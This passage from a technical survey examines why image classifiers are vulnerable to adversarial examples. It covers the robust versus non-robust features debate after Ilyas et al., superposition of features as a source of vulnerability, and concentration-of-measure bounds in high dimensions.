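The perturbation in Frei and colleagues' theorem contains real information about the classes, since a linear classifier that uses it as its weights labels new inputs correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that something similar is true of photographs. They argued that an attack changes patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class, on new images as well as on the training set.

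### Useful, robust and non-robust features

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation is left after the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

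$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but the attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Suppose an input consists of two numbers. The first averages $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.89. If an attacker can change either number by 0.2, the usefulness of the first drops to 0.72, but the usefulness of the second drops to $-0.89$.

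Nothing in ordinary training favours the large number. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind, in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 4 for the large number and 40 for the small one. The true class then has an average score of 8, and a change of 0.2 in the small number is enough to reduce that to zero.

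They also proved what training against an $\ell_2$ attacker with a small budget does to this classifier. It learns the same means, but it behaves as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were

$$\sigma_r^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\sigma^2+\tfrac14\sigma^4},$$

where $\lambda$ becomes smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With $\lambda=10$ the weights become 2.3 and 0.85. The average score is now 2.4, and no change of length 0.2 removes more than 0.5 of it. The price is a rise in ordinary error from 0.2% to 1.9%, since the classifier now makes little use of a good predictor.

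### Training on wrong labels

For photographs nobody has a list of features to check against these definitions. Ilyas and colleagues instead tested whether a network can learn the classes from perturbations alone:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For every training image they picked a target class and computed a perturbation, with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.5, that made the network answer with that class.
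3. They gave the altered image the target class as its label. A cat altered towards "deer" still looks like a cat, but its label is now "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images only, and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, this training set looks mislabelled throughout. With target classes chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. When the target was always the next class in the list, so that all cats were labelled "deer", it classified 43.7% correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

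The systematic version is the stricter test because the visible content also predicts the training labels. A network that learned from that content would label every unaltered cat a deer and get almost nothing right, so a network that reaches 43.7% must rely on the perturbations.

Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features can still help predict the labels after random relabelling. If a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, a perturbation towards "cat" may raise it by 0.1, which is far too little to reverse it. But because the labels are otherwise random, this small shift is correlated with them, and a network can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on both data sets using only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% on the test images after random relabelling, and 6.81%, worse than guessing, after systematic relabelling. At least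 some of the 63.3% therefore comes from robust features, but there is no sign that any of the 43.7% does.

Wallace (2019) raised a different doubt in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Networks can also learn to classify test images from unaltered training images that are all mislabelled, so Wallace sees the relabelling experiments as a special case of learning from a model's errors. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that learning from errors works because the errors contain useful features, which is what the relabelling experiment set out to show. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a meadow "frog", and a network trained on such mistakes learns the same association. This helps on test images only if green backgrounds really are more common with frogs.

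If attacks work through such features, vulnerability generalises for the same reason that accuracy does. These features predict labels across the whole distribution, so networks trained on different samples tend to learn them and rely on them to classify new images. An attacker who can reverse a feature in the training images can usually reverse it in new images too, and can usually fool other networks that use it. Ilyas and colleagues tested the claim about other networks on five network designs. The original network's attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from the systematically relabelled images, as the team had predicted, although five designs is a small sample.

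### A data set with only robust features

Their companion experiment tests whether ordinary training gives a robust network if the non-robust features are missing from the data. They took the values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as its robust features. For each training image $x$, they started from another training image, chosen at random, and changed it step by step until its values in that layer were close to those of $x$. They gave the resulting image the label of $x$. Any features that the robust network doesn't use should still match the random starting image, so they should not predict the label. As a control, they built a second data set in the same way from the features of an ordinary network.

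| Training method and data | Unaltered test images | Attacked, $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | Attacked, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training produced a network with some robustness when only the data changed, so the vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the data. But this network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one that supplied the features.

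### Perturbations that teach nothing

The relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations from one attack method contain useful features. It does not show that every harmful perturbation does. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed ones that don't. The method attacks a network $f$ while keeping ten other networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. At each step it lowers

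$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. A perturbation that added real evidence for $t$ would affect the other ten networks as well, and the second term penalises that.

At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary attacks (99.6%). But they transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the systematic relabelling. The new network classified 23.7% of unaltered test images correctly when trained on ordinary attacks, but only 2.5% when trained on the non-transferring ones. With the non-transferring attacks, 75.9% of its answers were the class after the correct one, because it had learned the visible content under the wrong labels.

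Nakkiran also constructed a data set in which, on any reasonable definition, no feature is non-robust. Every image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If pixel values run from $-1$ to $+1$, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted even the wrong labels. Perturbations of 0.01 per pixel then changed its predictions on almost all test images, although the same network was robust after a single pass through the data. So a weakness can extend to nearly every new input without being a feature of the data. Here the weakness comes from overfitting, which bends the network's decision boundary close to inputs it never saw.

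Nakkiran also criticises the definition of a non-robust feature. A robust feature can be redefined on inputs that never occur, so that it has the opposite sign right next to every real image. It is then as useful as before on real images, but a tiny perturbation reverses it. Every data set that has a robust feature therefore has a non-robust one too, so the definition can't be used to tell data sets apart. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded that their formal definition admits some similar artificial features. They rely on their experiments, which such features could not explain, because a network trained on perturbations that exploited them would fail on unaltered test images.

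### Features for which kind of learning?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should be useful however a network learns. They built data sets of robust and of non-robust features, as in the companion experiment. They trained networks on each data set with labels and with three methods that don't need labels: recognising two altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on the original images. For CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79% of the original accuracy under all four methods. Non-robust features did well when the network learned from labels, but retained only 31% under the worst of the other methods.

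Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This description seems right, but it doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, because a faint pattern can predict "cat" well and still be nearly useless for filling in a missing patch. The result does limit how far the vulnerability should spread. In their experiments, attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even if they had the same design. Networks trained without labels had non-robust features of their own, which were just as hard for the other methods to use.

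### Universal perturbations carry less of the signal

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal perturbations, which work on many images, contain fewer useful features than perturbations computed for each image. The opposite might be expected if useful features make attacks generalise. The researchers repeated the random relabelling on ten broad ImageNet classes, once with each kind of perturbation. Networks trained on the per-image perturbations classified 74.5% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for networks trained on universal ones and 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

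The signal shrinks quickly as more images share a perturbation, with test accuracy falling from 57.1% for two images to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. A smaller effective perturbation size per image doesn't explain the drop, because perturbations of half the size, computed for single images, gave 76.6%. Leakage of robust features doesn't account for all of the remaining signal, since universal perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ limit still gave 19.1% with systematic relabelling, compared with 26.5% with random relabelling.

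When magnified, universal perturbations show faint bird heads or the outlines of cars, and the parts that people recognise best are also the most effective. They still have some effect when shifted to another position, whereas an ordinary perturbation shifted by more than eight pixels does no better than chance. This is probably because a universal perturbation has to use a few patterns that the network responds to in any image, while an ordinary one can also use many patterns that work only in combination with the image it was made for. Park and colleagues suspect that the near-orthogonal universal perturbations of 2016 were less diverse than they seemed, because perturbations computed separately for the same target class look alike.

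*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar dependence on the image without any attacker. The study compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust one was right on 4.3%, which suggests that non-robust features help more often than they mislead. When the researchers removed the fine detail from the photographs that only the robust network got right, the ordinary network's accuracy on them rose to 31.8%, though it could only rise because it started at zero. They also transplanted the fine detail into other photographs, which was a more informative test, and the ordinary network repeated its original mistake in only 0.17% of cases.

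The strength of non-robust features therefore can't explain why a single perturbation fools a network on 80 or 90% of images. Much of this effect must come from the shared boundary directions and the curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured.

### How many attacks use features?

By 2019 it was clear that some adversarial examples use features of the data and others don't, but not how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this in January 2026 from how far attacks transfer. For each attacked network they trained four more of the same design, differing only in the random seed, and averaged their outputs into $\bar f$. If a perturbation changes real features, $\bar f$ should change as well. They measured

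$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between unaltered images of the two classes}},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A value near 1 means that, to the other networks, the image has changed as much as if someone had replaced it with one from the other class. A value near 0 means that the perturbation affects hardly anything but the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

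They tested the idea with Nakkiran's attack. Test accuracy under systematic relabelling was 33.4% with ordinary perturbations and 7.8% with the non-transferring ones. Under random relabelling, it was 62.0% and 11.3%. The non-transferring perturbations were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network returned 85.7% of these images to their original class, but it still assigned 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples to their target class.

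The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.10:

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, the smallest attacks mostly exploit bugs, and attacks of the usual size almost always change features. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, for example, only 23.1% of successful attacks have a value below 0.01. The figures also cover only the perturbations that a standard gradient attack finds. At 8/255 this attack hardly ever finds a bug, but Nakkiran's method found a non-transferring perturbation of that size for nearly every image, so the 0.2% figure does not estimate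 how many images have such a perturbation nearby.

A more basic limitation is that the metric counts any weakness that transfers as a feature of the data, even if it comes from the networks' shared design or training method. The relabelling check makes this less of a concern for extreme values than for intermediate ones.

Crawford and colleagues connect the bugs to sharpness. Around a bug, the loss for the target class has a narrow minimum, so a small random change to the image moves it out of that minimum. The loss is about as flat around adversarial examples that use features as it is around ordinary test images. Sharpness-aware training favours flat solutions by minimising the worst loss under small changes to the network's weights. At 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the flatter solutions left the non-robust features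 as they were. The average size of the smallest perturbation that changed features stayed at 0.38 in the $\ell_2$ norm, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

In the 2026 replication, a network trained on a data set of robust features had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on the first network used features rather than bugs, since only 9.6% had a value below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features had come back. They cite *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which suggests that many non-robust features are small, predictive parts of robust ones, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, an image can't contain the robust feature without its fragile parts, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on those parts.

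### What survives of the claim

The title of the 2019 paper is stronger than the claim Engstrom and colleagues say they intended. They accept that bugs exist, but argue that fixing them would not be enough, because standard attacks also reverse features that help on unaltered images. This claim has held up well, and the best evidence for it is the systematic relabelling result, which was replicated in 2026. The objections rule out the stronger reading, that non-robust features explain all adversarial examples or are necessary for the weakness to carry over to new inputs. There are also rival accounts of where the fragile patterns come from. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to the way networks store features.

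The features are real for data from the same source, but they predict labels poorly on other data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random relabelling on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides with nine classes, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy on unaltered test images, although leakage may account for part of that. When the test images were blurred, made noisier or changed in contrast, networks trained this way mostly did little better than guessing. Under the same changes, networks trained on the original slides fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, and adversarially trained ones fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. Avoiding non-robust features therefore lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points on slides like those in the training set, but may well raise it on noisier images or images from other scanners.

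## Does storing many features in few dimensions make networks vulnerable?

A network's hidden layer stores what it has extracted from an image as a list of numbers, often with fewer numbers than there are features to track. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that scores 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens using 4,096 numbers. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small models and suggested that it could make networks vulnerable to attack.

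### Five features in a plane

Most work on superposition assumes that a layer represents each feature as a direction. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ on some input and direction $v_i$, the layer holds the sum $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. To find out how strong feature $j$ is, the next layer can take the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$. For directions of length 1, this gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

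The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles.

A layer with two units has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose it has to store five features, represented by arrows of length 1 spaced 72° apart around a circle. The first arrow has an overlap $v_1\cdot v_i$ of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two arrows.

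If only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the readout for feature 1 is 0.31 when it should be 0. A network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero. The readout is then 0.69 for feature 2 and 0 for the others. But if features 2 and 5, the two neighbours of feature 1, are active together, their arrows add up to an arrow in feature 1's direction. The corrected readout is then 0.31 for feature 1 and 0 for features 2 and 5. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

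*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts overlapping features as superposition only if a decoder can recover each one to within a stated tolerance.

### How small pushes add up

Training adapts the network to inputs with few active features, but an attacker can change all the features slightly at once. In the plane, raising features 2 and 5 by 0.1 and lowering features 3 and 4 by 0.1 raises the readout for feature 1 by 0.22, without changing feature 1 itself.

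The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose that a layer with 20 units stores 100 features, and that a target feature has an overlap of about 0.2 in size with each of the other 99, which is roughly what an even arrangement gives. If three of the others are active with strength 0.5, the interference is at most 0.3, so subtracting 0.3 keeps the readout at zero. An attacker who changes each of the 99 by only 0.02, in the direction given by the sign of its overlap, shifts the readout by

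$$99\times0.2\times0.02\approx0.4 .$$

The calculation is the same as in the linear account, except that overlaps replace weights. Superposition adds a reason why a readout would respond to features unrelated to it.

A layer can be almost perfectly reliable on ordinary inputs and still have this weakness. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses layers that compute logical combinations, such as "feature A and feature B", from features stored in random directions. It finds how many dimensions such a layer needs for all its outputs to be almost certainly right on a random input with $k$ active features. With that many dimensions, the stored vector has a norm of about $\sqrt k$, or 32 for 1,024 active features. But a push in the right direction with a norm of order 1 makes one of the outputs wrong, however large $k$ is. The theorem doesn't establish how large a change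 to the input would be needed, because the push acts on the stored vector.

### Changing the amount of superposition

Real networks don't come with a list of their features, so the most direct tests use small models whose features the researcher chooses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis trained models that receive 100 numbers, each of which counts as one feature, squeeze them into 20 hidden units and try to reconstruct them:

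$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\max(0,\;W^{\top}h+b).$$

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. Rare features are seldom active together, so a model trained on sparse data stores more of them. They trained 30 models at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with perturbations of a tenth of the average input norm. The attack did more damage to models that stored more features per hidden unit. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation was about 0.99.

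Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. Gorton and Lewis therefore also varied robustness, by training models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs at the same levels of sparsity. These models were more robust and stored fewer features per unit. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust model.

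Vulnerability didn't depend only on the amount of superposition, however. It dipped at the sparsity where features pair up in opposite directions, and the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the features make models less vulnerable than others. The models also reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, and the attack raises the reconstruction error. The experiment therefore shows that superposition amplifies small changes, but not that it causes misclassification.

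Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features a model gives up under adversarial training. In one version of the data, 30 of the 100 features were large and 70 were 30 times smaller, to imitate robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 small features at each of four levels of sparsity, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. This connects superposition to the account based on non-robust features, since a model that stops using them has fewer features to store. But a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less to the squared error, so dropping it has very little effect on the model's performance. Dropping a non-robust feature that helps to classify photographs may reduce performance much more.

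### Indirect evidence from image networks

Gorton and Lewis had to estimate superposition indirectly in real networks. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's values by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained these on four ResNet18 models for ImageNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with increasing attack sizes. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' layer values better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder should do better when there are fewer features and less interference.

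Shi and colleagues object that other explanations for the better reconstruction remain untested. For example, values that vary along fewer dimensions are also easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlap just as much. A second measurement fits the theory more directly. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 dictionary directions on average, while images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker, single-step attack hardly changed the number.

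Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but computed an effective number of features from how evenly the activation is spread over the dictionary. If ten features share it equally, the number is ten. In small networks distinguishing only two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled this number. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deepest ones. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them.

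These results rule out the simple prediction that a network must reduce superposition to become robust. They don't necessarily contradict the ResNet18 result, since ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a much harder task. More features may also do little harm if the network arranges them well, and the effective number of features doesn't measure how they are arranged.

### Deriving the attack from the arrangement

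Stevinson and colleagues studied how the arrangement of features determines the attack. They built a classification task in which each number in the input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct class after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers, $h=W_ex$, and reads a score $z_c=w_c\cdot h$ for each class. An attacker wants to raise the score of a target class $t$ relative to the source class $s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between the two scores by

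$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W_e\delta=\delta\cdot W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

Among all perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon$, the dot product on the right is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta^\star=\epsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)\|_2}.$$

Entry $i$ of $\delta^\star$ is proportional to $v_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores input $i$. In the trained networks, $v_i$ is nearly the same as the direction used to read out the corresponding class.

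An attack from one class to another can also change the evidence for a third class, depending on that class's direction. Suppose three classes have directions in a plane, with class 1 pointing east and class 2 pointing north. An attack from class 1 to class 2 has to push $h$ towards the north-west. If class 3 points north-east, it is at right angles to this push, so its evidence doesn't change. If class 3 points south-east, the push lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 times as much as it lowers the evidence for class 1. The two networks have the same number of dimensions and classes, but they require different attacks.

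Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations predicted by the formula with those found by a standard gradient attack. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0.00. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a linear network $\delta^\star$ is the direction in which the difference between the two scores rises fastest. A gradient attack should therefore find something close to it whether or not the features overlap. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

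The experiments that varied the compression are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to store the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions and 20 classes, the same ratio of classes to dimensions, robust accuracy was 33.5%. So more compression made these networks more vulnerable, although wider networks were more robust at the same ratio.

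Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary. It is not necessary under the linear account, because a linear classifier with a single score is vulnerable without storing several features.

### Why the same attack works on another network

Two networks can store features in different hidden coordinates and still have the same best attack. Suppose that the second network's directions are those of the first, all rotated by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$. Its best attack then points along

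$$(QW_e)^{\top}Q(w_t-w_s)=W_e^{\top}Q^{\top}Q(w_t-w_s)=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. A rotation leaves the overlaps between features unchanged, and only the overlaps matter for the attack on the input. This also fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that perturbations of the image transferred between networks while perturbations of a hidden layer mostly did not.

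Whether two networks learn the same arrangement depends on the data. Features that are often active together interfere often, so training tends to place them where they disturb each other least. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds on three versions of their task and measured how often an attack made for one network succeeded on another:

- When all the inputs were independent, almost any arrangement would do, and networks settled on different ones. Attacks transferred 5% of the time.
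- When inputs from two classes tended to be active together, the data fixed the position of each pair but not of the pairs relative to one another. Transfer rose to 33%.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The experiment gives a concrete reason for the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013. Networks trained on different samples from the same source see the same correlations, and if these correlations are strong enough, the networks arrange their features similarly. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes of transfer, such as shared non-robust features or a shared design.

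### Does this hold for image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with the overlap between that class's direction and $w_t-w_s$. They excluded the source and target classes because the two measures would agree for those anyway. The table shows the averages for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255.

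| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

The narrower the layer, the better the overlaps predict which other classes an attack affects. For example, one perturbation meant to turn a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation also rose without a narrow layer when the researchers increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The layer's values then varied mainly along 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

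Part of this pattern follows from how the correlation is built. Both sets of pushes are linear functions of a vector in the narrow layer. If that layer has only two dimensions, an attack that moves roughly in the right direction affects all the other classes roughly as predicted. In ten dimensions, an attack can deviate from that direction in many more ways.

The last column is a bigger problem for the idea that superposition is the main cause. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions removes most of the overlap between the class directions, but the network remains almost as easy to fool. Stevinson and colleagues rightly use the same figures to show that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. The figures also show that overlap in the final layer isn't needed for the attacks to succeed,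 so the weakness may come from superposition in earlier layers, where nobody knows the features, or from something else.

Large-scale pretraining also seems to remove the shared arrangement. In a transformer pretrained on about 14 million images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the class directions were almost evenly spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. If attacks transfer between such networks, the arrangement of the final layer can't be the reason.

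### One perturbation for many inputs

The formula for $\delta^\star$ in the linear toy network doesn't contain the input $x$, so the same perturbation carries over to new inputs of the source class, as it would in any linear model, with or without superposition. But it covers only one pair of classes and may do nothing to inputs from a third. In a deep network, a perturbation's effect on the hidden layers also depends on the image, so the overlaps alone don't show whether one perturbation will work on many images. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues measured the fooling rate of a fixed perturbation on unseen inputs.

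The closest evidence comes from *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks whose layers are easy to compress because a few directions or units dominate. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. If 100 such factors all equal 1, the layer amplifies no perturbation. If one factor equals 10 and the rest are 0, the square root of the sum of squares is the same, but the layer amplifies any perturbation along that one direction tenfold. For the first layer, this direction depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. In the paper's experiments, this kind of compressibility made networks more vulnerable, even after adversarial training, and contributed to universal adversarial examples.

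Superposition and a few dominant directions often occur together, but they are different properties. If a layer represents many classes in few dimensions, their directions must overlap, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the attack, as the three-class example shows. A direct test would vary the amount of superposition and measure how often one fixed perturbation changes a network's classification of new images.

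## Does high dimension put an adversarial example near every input?

The explanations so far depend on how the network's boundary bends, which features it uses and how it stores them. In 2018 several groups asked whether the number of dimensions alone could explain adversarial examples. If so, classifiers of every design would have them near almost all inputs, including inputs they had never seen, and better training could not remove them.

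### Distances under a Gaussian

Suppose that each of an input's 3,072 values is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so the input's length is almost always close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong exactly when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a first value above 0, and raising that value by at most 2.33, or about 4% of the input's length, turns any of them into an error. As in the linear account, a random perturbation would have to be about 55 times as long to have the same effect.

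Giving the error region another shape cannot move it farther away from the typical input. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains it as a relative of a fact about the plane, where a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. Under a Gaussian, the corresponding shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Among all sets with the same probability, it gains the least when one adds every point within a distance $\eta$. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$, this means for any error region $E$ that

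$$\Pr\big[x\text{ lies within }\eta\text{ of }E\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\Pr[E])+\eta\big).$$

With an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$, so a distance of 2.33 gives $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the dimension, but they shrink relative to the typical length of an input, which grows with the square root of the dimension. Mathematicians use the term concentration of measure for this effect, in which almost all of the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small.

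### What the theorems of 2018 assume

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer et al., 2018) proves a bound of this kind for an artificial data set. One class is spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.10 for 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%.

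They also trained a network on 50 million such points and found no error among 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At one error in 10 million, the bound allows an average distance of at most about 0.23, so the network was not unusually fragile for its accuracy.

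This bound does not constrain a model without errors, and such models exist for the two spheres. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when Gilmer and colleagues trained it on unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on this data set, with or without an attack. It relies on the distance between two random points on a sphere of radius $r$, which is nearly always about $r\sqrt2$ and hardly changes under a small perturbation.

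*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved the most general version for classifiers that make errors. Its concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If the error rate exceeds $\alpha(b)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Otherwise, at least half would lie farther than $b$ from every error. By definition, at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs can lie farther than $b$ from that half. The errors make up more than this share, so at least one of them would lie within $b$ of that half, a contradiction.

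The theorem matters only if $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows. It does for Gaussian data, for data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and for data with independent values when the attacker's budget is the number of values changed. With 3,072 independent values and an error rate of 1%, changing 128 of them is enough to cause an error on at least half of the inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly for photographs.

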